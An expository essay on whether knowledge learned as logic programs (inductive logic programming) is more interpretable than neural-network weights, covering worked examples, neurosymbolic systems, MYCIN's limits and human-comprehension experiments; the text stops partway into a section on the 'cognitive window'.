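# Is Symbolic Learned Knowledge More Interpretable Than Neural Representations?

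## Symbolic, neural and hybrid representations of learned knowledge

A machine-learning system may store what it learns from examples as a short list of if-then rules or as millions of numbers. The rules are a symbolic representation, made up of discrete expressions that a program combines by explicit steps of inference. The numbers are a neural representation, which stores knowledge in the weights of a neural network and expresses it in activations, the values the network's units take when it runs. Many researchers who work on rule learning believe the symbolic form serves people better because a person can read what the machine has learned.

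Interpretability matters most to whoever has to check a system before relying on it. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively and fewer of them died. The pattern in the records was real, and a test on more records of the same kind would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needs care first might have withheld the treatment that was keeping asthmatics alive. Someone who can see what the model has learned might catch this kind of error, which an accuracy score does not reveal.

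### Rules, predicates and background knowledge

Inductive logic programming (ILP), which Stephen Muggleton founded as a field in 1991, is the branch of machine learning that learns logic programs. Its smallest unit is the atom, a predicate applied to some arguments. A predicate is a symbol for a property or a relation, so enjoys_lego(alice) is an atom stating that Alice enjoys lego. A clause is a rule built from atoms. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, give the example of four people, only one of them happy, and the clause that picks her out:

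```
happy(A) ← lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A)
```

The arrow means "if", the comma means "and", and the capital letter is a variable that can stand for anyone. The learner starts with the facts about jobs and tastes as background knowledge and has to find the rule. Cropper and Dumančić note that a neural learner given the same facts as a table would produce "a table of numbers" that weight the columns.

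Background knowledge can contain relations as well as columns of facts. One line of logic defines addition over all natural numbers, whereas a table would need n³ features to cover just the first n.

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, define the learning problem by three sets of atoms without variables: the background B, the positive examples P and the negative examples N. A solution is a set of clauses R such that

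- B and R together entail every atom in P;
- B and R together entail no atom in N.

B and R entail an atom if it is true in every situation where B and R hold. Evans and Grefenstette use a restricted logical language, Datalog, in which a computer can test this by forward chaining. The computer starts with the known facts, adds the head of any rule whose body those facts satisfy, and repeats until nothing new appears. Under the definition, one mislabelled example can rule out the intended program, so Cropper and Dumančić set a looser goal of entailing as many positives and as few negatives as possible.

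### Learning which numbers are even

Evans and Grefenstette illustrate the definition with even numbers. The background states that 0 is zero and lists which number follows which: zero(0), succ(0,1), succ(1,2) and so on up to succ(9,10). The positive examples are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the negative examples are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. These three clauses solve the problem:

```
even(X)    ← zero(X)
even(X)    ← even(Y), succ2(Y,X)
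succ2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

To derive that 4 is even, one applies them to the background facts:

1. zero(0) is a fact, so even(0) follows.
2. succ(0,1) and succ(1,2) are facts, so succ2(0,2) follows. In the same way succ(2,3) and succ(3,4) give succ2(2,4).
3. even(0) and succ2(0,2) give even(2).
4. even(2) and succ2(2,4) give even(4).

The same procedure never reaches even(3). That would require even(1), and 1 is neither zero nor two more than any number in the background.

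The background does not contain succ2. The learner introduced it, a step ILP researchers call predicate invention. The term slightly overstates what the system did, because Evans and Grefenstette had specified beforehand that the program could use one extra predicate with two arguments, and the system had only to find its definition. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) report in their review, *Inductive logic programming at 30*, that most systems able to invent predicates still need guidance of this kind. The system did not choose the names even and succ2 either. The program it learned had "target" and "pred" in their place.

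That system, differentiable ILP, finds its rules by gradient descent, the numerical method used to train neural networks. Across 200 random starting points, 48.5% of runs on this task produced rules that correctly classified unseen numbers above 10. Evans and Grefenstette do not consider the failures a serious defect, since one can repeat the training and keep the program with the lowest training error.

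### The same task in a neural network

Now give the eleven numbers to a small neural network. A hand-made example is enough to show the difference. Let the network have one input for each number from 0 to 10, two hidden units A and B, and one output. Presenting the number 4 switches on the input for 4, and the two weights leading from that input set the activations of A and B. The output subtracts B from A and answers "even" if the result is positive. Suppose that training left these values, among others:

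| Number | Unit A | Unit B | A − B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | odd |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | even |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | even |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | −1 | odd |

Every answer is correct, but no cut-off on unit A's value separates even numbers from odd ones, because in ascending order its values belong to an odd number, an even one, an odd one and an even one. No cut-off works for unit B either. Only the difference between the two units' values distinguishes even from odd. The network's answers also don't determine the size of its weights, since multiplying every weight into A by ten and dividing the weight from A to the output by ten leaves every answer unchanged. It is therefore hard to see what the 5 in the row for number 4 could stand for on its own. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error at the output, and nothing in that process favours a weight that means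 something by itself.

This is a weaker conclusion than "networks are unreadable". Someone who discovers A minus B has found a feature, which is a property that the network represents, in this case as a direction in its activations. A single weight can sometimes be legible too. If the inputs were binary digits, one weight on the last digit could be enough to perform the task. But training does not guarantee legible weights, and a person who sees only the numbers cannot tell whether the weights are legible.

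They also cannot easily tell how far the knowledge generalises. The toy network has no input for 12, while the three clauses cover 12 once the background facts extend that far. Evans and Grefenstette measured a similar gap on a harder task, deciding from two images of handwritten digits whether the left number is smaller than the right. A plain network that had seen 2 with 3 and 3 with 4, but never 2 with 4, had no basis for an answer on the missing pair. Differentiable ILP still performed well with 70% of the number pairs missing from training. The comparison is somewhat uneven because their system can express only general rules with variables, so it has to generalise. But a reader can see from the rules that they are general, whereas the plain network's weights do not show that it fails to generalise.

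### Hybrid systems

Hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols or rules, but the field has no agreed definition of neurosymbolic AI. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) proposes a formal one that pairs a logic with a "belief function", typically a neural network that weights the possible truth values of the symbols. In the paper's running example, a network takes a camera image from a mathematics department and outputs a probability for each of the symbols happy, coffee and publication. A rule states that happiness requires coffee or a publication. Inference adds up the belief in every combination of truth values that satisfies the rule. If the network outputs 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the three are independent, the only combination that breaks the rule (happy, no coffee, no publication) has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the rule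 holds with probability 0.64.

That definition covers many systems but does not specify which part of each came from training, the main thing a reader of learned knowledge needs to know.

In some hybrids, people write the rules and a neural network learns the symbols. *DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a programming language of the same name and includes a program for adding two handwritten digits. A human-written rule defines the sum of two images as the sum of the digits they show, and a neural network supplies the predicate *digit*, which links an image to a number from 0 to 9. The rule is easy to understand, but everything the program learned in training is in the network's weights.

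The reverse arrangement keeps the symbols fixed and learns the rules. Evans and Grefenstette froze the weights of a network that already recognised digits and fed its output to differentiable ILP as graded facts. An image of a 2 might give 0.8 for "this is 2" and 0.1 each for 4 and 5. Trained only on labels for whether each image showed an even number, the system learned rules with two invented predicates, recognisably "even" and "odd", each defined in terms of the other.

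Dai and Muggleton (2020), in *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*, learn a symbolic program and a neural network together. They observed that almost all neurosymbolic models of the time assumed a strong, ready-made knowledge base, and asked where that knowledge would come from. Their system receives a sequence of unlabelled digit images and either the sum or the product of the digits. It must infer both the program and the digit labels, and each depends on the other. Images of 1, 2 and 3 with the answer 6 fit both a program that adds and one that multiplies. If the untrained network misreads the 1 as a 2, a program that multiplies only the last two digits fits as well. The system proposes a program, works out which digit labels would make its answers correct, keeps the most probable combination, and retrains the network on those labels. After training on sums of two to five digits,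 it recognised single digits with about 95% accuracy. On sequences of 100 digits, its sums were off by 6.6 on average, while every recurrent network in the comparison was off by more than 400. The learned program is readable, but it still depends on a neural network to recognise the digits.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton argues that a claim about interpretability means little until it fixes a definition, and he separates several that people tend to merge.

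A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the output. The three clauses for even numbers are simulatable, and so is the toy network, since a person only has to look up two numbers and subtract.

A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The clauses are also decomposable, once the reader has worked out that succ2 means "two more than". The toy network is not, because weights like that 5 have no intuitive explanation. So a model can be simulatable without being decomposable, as Lipton uses the words. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) instead treats the notions as nested levels, with every simulatable model also decomposable. Lipton's usage is more helpful here because it lets us state exactly what the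 small network lacks.

Decomposability can also be deceptive, because a weight that seems to have a plain meaning may depend on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may change sign depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

A weaker requirement is that a person can explain a *single decision*. This can be possible even when a person cannot simulate the whole model. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, for example, but any one case follows a short path through it. The logic program's four-step derivation of even(4) is a faithful explanation, meaning that it describes the computation that produced the answer. Explanations of a network's decisions often come from a separate procedure. For instance, a saliency map marks the pixels whose changes would most affect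 the output. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may yield a very different map, and that a procedure tuned to please its audience may produce plausible but misleading explanations.

Lipton also describes algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training method, such as whether one can prove that it converges to a unique solution. Differentiable ILP does poorly by this standard because about half its runs fail on the even-numbers task, though the successful runs produce readable programs.

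These notions do not include a procedure for measuring them. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves as one variable changes. ILP researchers have mostly preferred Donald Michie's criterion that people should perform better after studying what the machine learned.

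### Understanding and verifying

Evans and Grefenstette write that a learned logic program can be "inspected, understood, and verified", but verification does not require understanding. Verifying a system means establishing that it has a stated property on every input in some range. The toy network can be verified by running it on its eleven inputs and comparing its answers with the correct ones, although this does not explain what the 5 means. A computer can likewise check the consequences of a Datalog program with far more clauses than a person could read, because forward chaining in Datalog always terminates. Equally readable programs can also differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, looks much like Datalog, but it is Turing-complete, so no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary Prolog program will even halt.

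Understanding a program sometimes lets a reader prove how it behaves. Any derivation of even(X) either starts from zero or adds two to a number already shown to be even, so the three clauses can never produce an odd number, however many background facts there are. Testing individual numbers could not prove this for all of them.

Verification also requires someone to state the property to be checked. Few people would have thought to specify in advance that asthma must never lower the estimated risk of dying from pneumonia. A doctor who reads the model can notice that it does, and a verifier can check the property only after that.

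## The argument that knowledge learned as logic explains itself

A doctor can notice a wrong rule about asthma only if she can read the model. For reasons like this, some researchers have argued since the early 1980s that a machine should learn its knowledge in readable form from the start, so that nobody has to decipher it afterwards. Such knowledge would be self-documenting, because the program would also be its own manual.

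### Comprehensibility as a goal of machine learning

The idea is older than ILP. Duch, Setiono and Zurada (2004) recall that machine learning began with the explicit goal of finding rules that people could express in natural language and that would resemble a human expert's. Michalski's *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (1983) made this goal a requirement, the comprehensibility postulate, under which computer induction should yield symbolic descriptions "semantically and structurally similar" to those a human expert might produce from the same observations. A list of ten thousand correct rules is a symbolic description, but it would not meet this requirement because no expert would write it.

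The practical motive came from expert systems, programs that gave advice in a narrow field by applying rules that specialists had supplied. The hard part was getting a complete set of rules from the specialists. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie described how a computer could instead induce the rules from specialists' decisions on example cases. He defined an expert system as a source of explanation as well as advice, so the induced rules had to be suitable for showing to users.

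Michie's standard for learning rose over the decade. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982) he defined machine learning by its results: the information a machine delivers becomes more accurate, larger in amount, or cheaper or faster to deliver. Intelligibility to the user was a "further desideratum". By 1988 he had built it into a scale with three criteria:

- **Weak:** the learner's predictions improve as it receives more data.
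- **Strong:** the learner also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form.
- **Ultra-strong:** the learner also teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied the data alone.

The ultra-strong criterion includes the strong one, which requires symbolic form. A system that used pictures to teach people what a neural network had learned would therefore fail the ultra-strong criterion, however much they learned. The scale assumes that symbolic form is valuable and does not test whether it is.

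Most of the field focused on predictive accuracy instead. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook defines a learning program as one whose performance at some class of tasks, as measured by P, improves with experience. Riddle (1998) repeats the definition in an online review of machine learning. P can be anything measurable, including comprehensibility, though ILP researchers often describe the definition as one of predictive accuracy alone. In practice the definition favoured accuracy because it was easy to measure, unlike comprehensibility.

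The older view is still widely accepted. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call it "conventional wisdom" that rule sets are more interpretable than other models. They do not challenge that belief, but they question a related one, that simpler rule sets are more interpretable than complex ones.

### The premises

Researchers tend to assert the conclusion in a sentence or two, so one has to piece together the reasoning behind it. A fair reconstruction has five premises:

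1. A learned logic program is explicit text.
2. The symbols in the text have meanings that the reader knows.
3. The text is what runs. The computer produces its answers by executing it.
4. People can follow the text.
5. Nobody can reliably recover equivalent text from a trained neural network.

The conclusion is that if people need to read what a machine has learned, the machine must acquire its knowledge in symbolic form.

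It is easy to grant that a logic program is explicit text, but this achieves little by itself. Anyone can rewrite the toy network for even numbers as a logic program:

```
even(X) ← a(X,P), b(X,Q), greater(P,Q)
a(3,1)    b(3,2)
a(4,5)    b(4,4)
...
```

The facts under the rule list the activations of the two hidden units for each number. This program is explicit and executable, and a person can follow every step. But a reader learns no more from it than from the original table of activations, because *a* and *b* stand for nothing familiar. The three clauses that define even numbers are better because they are general and use words the reader already knows, such as "zero" and "successor". Alonso, Castiello and Mencar make a similar point in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems* about fuzzy rules, which use graded terms such as "warm". They call such rules self-explanatory, mainly because people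 express the terms in natural language. A learned program doesn't automatically come with familiar words (the predicate that differentiable ILP invented was labelled "pred"), and a familiar word can also mislead.

The argument also assumes that the program's text is what runs. If so, a person can find out why the system gave an answer by reading the program, whereas a separately written description might be wrong about it. Some hybrid systems lack this property because they use logical rules only during training, as a penalty that pushes a network towards obeying them, and afterwards only the network runs. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, argue for keeping the rules as an explicit component so that a person can inspect how they contributed to each prediction.

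People can inspect a logic program without understanding it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, infer comprehensibility from inspectability when they write that ILP's hypotheses are "inspectable by humans and therefore provide transparency and comprehensibility". Michie had already seen this problem. He thought of the programs fit for human understanding as a "human window", which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes as the right balance of storage and computation. Symbolic programs can miss this balance in either direction. In chess, a table with the best move for every position in an endgame requires almost no calculation but is too large to memorise, while an instruction to search every possible continuation fits on one line but requires too much calculation for anyone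 to do in their head. Whether people can follow a given program is therefore an empirical question, which ILP researchers have studied in experiments with human readers.

### Why the knowledge would have to be symbolic from the start

The "must" in the conclusion depends on the premise that nobody can reliably recover the text later. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to believe this premise. According to the paper, the neural logic machine, which represents logical formulas with multilayer perceptrons (a standard kind of neural network), may be impossible to interpret as rules once trained, because no standard translation from such networks to logic exists.

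Their remedy is to restrict the network while it learns. In a logical neural network, a unit that is supposed to mean "x and y" computes

β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y)

and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Training can choose β and the weights w₁ and w₂, but only within constraints that keep the output low when either input is low and high when both are high. Suppose that values up to 0.3 count as low and values from 0.7 as high. Weights of 4 and a β of 3.1 then satisfy the constraints. Inputs of 0.7 and 0.7 give 3.1 − 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.7, which is high. Inputs of 1 and 0.3 give 3.1 − 0 − 2.8 = 0.3, which is low. The constraints forbid a weight of zero on y, for example, because the unit would then ignore y and no longer mean "and". A reader can therefore take the unit as an "and" without studying its weights.

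This is still a neural network trained by gradient descent. Acquiring knowledge "in symbolic form" thus restricts the learned result but not the training method.

The lack of a standard translation does not prove that translation is impossible. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) had already presented an algorithm that queries a trained network and builds a decision tree that approximates it. How much an approximation loses has to be tested by experiment and could differ from one network to another.

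If someone could reliably turn trained networks into equivalent readable programs, there would be no need to learn in logic, even if every other premise were true. One could train a network and read the translation. The other premises support only the more modest conclusion that learning in logic is one way to get readable knowledge. The knowledge is readable because the text is explicit, the symbols are familiar and people can follow the program. The program is also a faithful account of the system's behaviour because the system runs it.

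The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that a symbolic learner can learn the task well enough for its program to be worth reading. Van de Merckt and Decaestecker observe that the most comprehensible representations are usually not the best at classification. Zhang and colleagues concede that ILP's logic is brittle, handles noise poorly, and has trouble expressing complex non-linear boundaries between classes. A symbolic learner may produce no usable logic program for a task that a network performs accurately, such as recognising handwritten digits from pixels.

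### Three claims about readability

People who say that symbolic knowledge is more readable than neural knowledge may have quite different claims in mind:

- A logic program is easier to read than a tensor, the array of numbers in which a network stores its weights.
- A logic program is easier to read than a neural network that performs equally well on the same task.
- Only a system that learns in symbolic form can give people readable knowledge.

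Evans and Grefenstette, who defend the comparison with a tensor, open their paper with three advantages of ILP, the first of which is readability. The other two concern learning more than reading. ILP can generalise from a handful of examples because it is biased towards short general programs over large collections of special cases. It also supports reuse, since one can paste the program from one training session into the background knowledge for the next. These would be good reasons to learn in logic even if nobody read the result, although short programs are presumably easier to read as well.

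In a footnote, they write that human readability is "a much touted feature of ILP systems", but that programs become less readable when they grow large and contain many invented predicates. They add that even a complex machine-generated program will be easier to understand than a large tensor of floating-point numbers.

The footnote cites earlier ILP work for the concession but nothing for the comparison. The comparison is probably true, but people rarely try to understand a network by reading its raw weights. They use software to find features and circuits. The footnote compares a logic program with about the least helpful presentation of a network, so it does not settle which is easier to understand once each has the best tools available.

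Testing the claim about equal performance would require a logic program and a neural network with similar accuracy on the same task, and readers who study one or the other. This is hard to arrange because the two approaches do well on different tasks. Some tasks have no logic program accurate enough to compare with a large network, and on the tasks where ILP does well, a person may be able to understand a small network too.

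The claim that only symbolic learning will do is much stronger, and no number of cases in which symbolic knowledge is more interpretable than tensors could establish it. One dependable method for extracting readable and faithful accounts from ordinary trained networks would refute it. The other two claims could still hold if those accounts took far more work than reading a logic program.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

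The best-known early objection concerns hand-written rules. MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. If a doctor asked why it needed a piece of information, it could display the rule it was trying to apply. MYCIN should have been an ideal case for the argument, because its rules were explicit, used medical terms, and were the same rules the program executed.

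William Clancey tried to use those rules to teach medical students, and in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) he explained why they were not enough. One of his examples is a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The rule leaves out the reason, which doctors know, that the drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently. A student who knows only the rule can apply it but cannot judge whether it should still hold when the infection is life-threatening and no other drug will work.

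Other omissions concerned strategy. One rule about meningitis checked first whether the patient was an adult and then whether the patient was an alcoholic. MYCIN checked conditions in order, so it never asked whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rule's writers had used the order to encode a piece of common sense, but the rule did not state that the order mattered or why.

A defender of symbols can reply that rules can represent these things too. A logic program can state that tetracycline stains growing teeth and that doctors avoid permanent harm when they have an alternative, and then derive the prohibition. Clancey and his colleagues took this approach in a successor called NEOMYCIN, where they wrote the diagnostic strategy as explicit rules, separate from the medical facts. His objection is therefore compatible with symbolic representation, but it counts against the assumption that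 any set of rules that works will also contain its own explanation.

The reply is weaker when a machine learns the rules. The people who wrote MYCIN's rules knew the reasons and left them out, but hospital records may never have included them. A learner given past prescriptions could discover that doctors don't give tetracycline to young children, and its rule would be short, accurate and easy to read. But the rule wouldn't mention the drug's effect on teeth unless someone had put the relevant pharmacology into the background knowledge. The pneumonia model likewise contained the pattern about asthma but not the reason for it. A learned program can show how it reached an answer, but it may not include the reason its rules hold or the circumstances in which they would stop holding.

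### Symbols for communication

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm for Explainable and Advisable AI Systems* (2022), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish using symbols to give people and machines a common language from using them to give the machine abstractions for its own reasoning. Discussions of neurosymbolic AI often merge these two motives. They consider it undecided whether capable AI systems will need symbols for internal reasoning. But they argue that a system should maintain a symbolic interface however it reasons internally, because people will want to give it advice in symbols and will expect explanations in the same terms.

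Van de Merckt and Decaestecker had proposed such an arrangement. Their system, GEM, learns a concept at two levels. A neural network does the classifying, and a set of symbolic rules describes to people what the network has learned. Separating the two tasks allows the rules to be readable without making the classification worse.

The drawback is that the system no longer runs the text that people read. Van de Merckt and Decaestecker call the description "approximately correct", so the rules and the network may give different answers on some inputs. Someone who reads the rules to catch an error like the one about asthma could miss it if the approximation left it out. How serious this is depends on the use. A user who wants to tell a household robot to stay out of the kitchen needs little more than a shared word for "kitchen". An inspector who has to approve a medical model needs to know that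 its rules describe what the model will do. Kambhampati and colleagues make a good case that the first kind of user needs symbols, but the argument for symbolic learning rests on the inspector's need.

### The claim in 2026

Recent statements of the argument are more guarded and usually concern systems that are partly neural. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) surveys machines that automate research. Adam, a robot scientist from King's group, held both its background biology and its competing hypotheses about yeast in logic. It chose experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis from the results. Adam itself needed explicit hypotheses to choose its experiments, which is a reason to value them that does not depend much on human readers.

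King wants systems that combine neural learning with logic, probability, causal reasoning, simulation and formal scientific records. Such a system needs symbols, though much of what it learns could remain in weights. He acknowledges that deep networks often predict accurately without the explicit symbolic theories that science has traditionally favoured, and his most prominent example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. But he argues that prediction alone does not amount to formulating explanatory hypotheses or designing decisive experiments.

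Marra and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a 2026 workshop on neurosymbolic methods, specify when a hybrid system deserves to be called interpretable. They write that neurosymbolic models can "typically be regarded as interpretable by design" on two conditions:

- the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded;
- the neural and symbolic components attach the same meanings to the symbols.

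The bound on complexity matters because a person could not follow millions of reasoning steps, even if every step were explicit and the answer provably correct. Symbolic reasoning can easily reach that scale, and the same paper praises logical solvers for handling problems with millions of variables. Shared meaning is required because a network can learn to use a symbol for something its designers did not intend and still give correct answers, a failure that researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

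When both conditions hold, a person can trace which symbols led to a prediction and intervene. In De Smet and De Raedt's example of the mathematics department, suppose someone sees that there is no coffee in the image and corrects the network's probability for coffee from 0.5 to 0. The one combination that breaks the rule now has probability 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the probability that the rule holds falls from 0.64 to 0.28. The person can follow the whole change, and Marra and colleagues suggest that the system could learn from such corrections.

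But this trace doesn't show why the network gave coffee a probability of 0.5. Marra and colleagues say that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not cover how the neural component produced its symbols. To investigate that, they suggest looking for circuits inside the network or training a replacement model that is easier to study. Both methods try to make a network's knowledge readable after training, which the original argument assumed nobody could do reliably.

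## Experiments on whether people understand learned logic programs

The argument for symbolic learning assumes that people can follow the logic programs a machine learns. Researchers can test this fairly directly by showing people a program, taking it away and asking them questions about it. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported such trials in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They knew of no earlier attempt to test whether any learner met Michie's ultra-strong criterion, even though he had proposed it thirty years before.

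### Measuring comprehension

Their test works like the reading tests that schools give to children, where a pupil reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which require inference. Muggleton and colleagues replace the passage with a program along these lines:

```
father(john,mary)
mother(mary,harry)
p1(A,B) ← mother(A,B)
p1(A,B) ← father(A,B)
p(A,B)  ← p1(A,C), p1(C,B)
```

The question is whether p(john,harry) is true. John is Mary's father, so p1(john,mary) is true. Mary is Harry's mother, so p1(mary,harry) is also true. The last rule combines these two facts to give p(john,harry), so the answer is yes. Someone who notices that p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent" can answer without working through the rules.

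The *comprehensibility* C(S,P) of a program P for a population S is the mean accuracy with which members of S use P to classify randomly chosen new cases after studying it briefly and without seeing it again. If a group classifies 80% of the cases correctly, C is 0.8 for that group. Because comprehensibility depends on the readers, calling logic programs comprehensible means little without saying for whom.

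A predicate is *public* for a population if everyone in it already knows the predicate, and *private* otherwise. For most people, father is public and p1 is private. Predicates that a learner invents usually start out private.

### Family relations with and without familiar names

The first experiment tested what makes a program easier to follow. The participants were 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken at least one Prolog course. They worked through programs for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, with the main relation named p in each. Each program came with seven questions. Five asked whether p held between two given people, and two asked who would satisfy it.

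Some students saw the familiar predicates father and mother, while others saw q1 and q2, with two-letter codes for the people. For each student, two of the four programs included an extra predicate, p1, that stood for "parent".

An extra predicate can make a program much shorter. Without a predicate for "parent", defining great-grandparent takes eight rules, one for each possible sequence of mothers and fathers. Muggleton and colleagues measure a program's length by counting every occurrence of a predicate, function or variable, and by this measure the eight rules have a length of 96. Adding p1, a predicate that means "parent", reduces the program to three rules with a length of 24.

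This saving made surprisingly little difference. The extra predicate seemed to help only with great-grandparent, and only for students who saw private names and had not yet tried to say what the relation meant. That result was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and it could easily be chance because there were several combinations of conditions to examine.

Familiar names made programs easier to follow. Students who could say what a program meant also answered more questions correctly, but the reason is unclear. Knowing that p means "grandparent" may make the questions easier, or people who are good at tracing rules may be better at both tasks. Requiring some students to name the relation before answering the questions did not improve their scores, which is weak evidence against the first explanation.

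The hardest program was ancestor, which is short but refers to itself. It defines a person's ancestors as their parents and their parents' ancestors. Only 32 of the 78 students named it correctly, although all of them had studied Prolog, where such definitions are routine.

Two details of the procedure probably made the programs look more comprehensible than they were. The researchers excluded six students who answered "don't know" to more than half the questions, and who may have found the programs hardest to follow. The experiment also showed each program again next to the first question or the request for a name, whereas the definition requires people to manage without seeing it again.

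### A rule that students could apply but not discover

The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised "grandparent" as "exothermic", a concept in an imaginary chemistry, so that nobody could recognise it from family life. Metagol, an ILP system, learned four rules for the concept from a few positive and negative examples.

Of 43 students with a good background in Prolog, 22 first studied the same examples on their own, tried to write down the rule, and took a seven-question test. They then saw Metagol's rules and took another test of the same kind. The other 21 did an unrelated task instead of studying the examples, then saw the rules.

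| Group | Material studied before the test | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples first | Examples only | 1.76 |
| Examples first | Examples, then Metagol's rules | 5.24 |
| Rules only | Metagol's rules | 4.33 |

Only one of the 22 students found the correct rule unaided. The researchers left this student out of the means, but including the student's full marks would have raised the first score only to about 2.0.

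Practice could account for part of the rise from 1.76 to 5.24, because the same people took both tests. The students who saw only the rules took just one test, so practice can't explain their score of 4.33. Comparing the two groups therefore gives better evidence. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) later called this kind of difference the *explanatory effect*, defined as people's accuracy after a machine's explanation minus their accuracy after studying the examples alone. Here it is 4.33/7 − 1.76/7, or about 0.37.

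The score of 1.76 is oddly low. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so someone who guessed on those and left the other two blank would score 2.5 on average. Presumably many students had given up on the first test, and some of the measured effect may come from people who were willing to answer once they had some information to use.

Muggleton and colleagues call the result the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. They conclude that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to apply once someone has stated the rule. That would be useful in science, where researchers could use rules found by a machine. But the result is rather weak evidence for symbolic learning, because it is not very surprising that students do better with the answer than without it, and the experiment did not compare the rules with other ways of conveying the same answer, such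 as a diagram or an English sentence.

### Helpful and harmful explanations in a game

Ai and colleagues looked for negative explanatory effects, where a machine's explanation leaves people worse off. They first ran trials using Noughts and Crosses with undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that recruits people for small online tasks. None of these trials showed a consistent effect. The researchers thought the adults already knew the game too well to improve and the explanations had overwhelmed the children.

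They then disguised Noughts and Crosses as the Island Game, which has nine territories, three on each of three islands. Every territory holds one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets match the lines on a Noughts and Crosses board, but the player no longer sees them as lines.

An ILP system called MIPlain learned a winning strategy for the first player. Its background knowledge covered the legal moves, how to recognise a win, and how to count pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its two rules for a win in two moves amount to this single one, written for Noughts and Crosses with the learner playing x:

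```
win_2(A,B) ← move(A,B), number_of_pairs(B,x,2), number_of_pairs(B,o,0)
```

To win in two moves, you make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so you complete the other. To win in three moves, you first make a single pair that the opponent has to block, then reach a position where the two-move strategy works.

The participants saw pictures of game positions with short English texts instead of MIPlain's rules. The researchers had translated these texts from the rules, with some adjustments by hand. Everyone answered 15 questions before training and 15 afterwards. During training, everyone chose between two moves in each of nine positions and found out which was right, but only one group also saw an explanation.

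The main sample came from Mechanical Turk. Of 90 participants, Ai and colleagues analysed the 58 whose scores before training were within one standard deviation of the mean, which removed people who already played well and people who seemed to be struggling with the interface. The two groups of 29 did about equally well beforehand. After training, the results depended on how far ahead a player had to look:

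- For wins in one move, the explanations made no difference.
- For wins in two moves, people who had seen explanations did better than people who had not (p = 0.028).
- For wins in three moves, people who had seen explanations did worse than they had before training (p = 0.005).

The evidence of harm is statistically stronger than the evidence of benefit. A simple correction for testing three kinds of question would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the benefit would not be significant at that level. However, the p-value reported for the harm is for a fall in the explained group's own score, while the paper defines a harmful explanation by comparison with people who studied alone. The abstract makes that comparison too, so the finding may well hold in both senses.

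A second sample of students at the University of Bamberg was too small to confirm either result. Thirteen took part, but the performance analysis included only nine, two of whom had studied alone.

Ai and colleagues also asked some participants to describe the strategy behind their moves. For wins in two moves, 2 of 37 answers from Mechanical Turk workers who had seen explanations were of high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from those who had not. Students did better, with 9 of 23 high-quality answers from those who had seen explanations and 1 of 9 from those who had not. Nobody gave a good description of the three-move strategy. Most of the online participants who benefited from the explanations therefore probably could not have repeated them, so better play is only indirect evidence that someone understands the program behind the advice.

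### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing a "cognitive window", a range within which a learned program can help people. The window has one bound on learning the program and another on using it.

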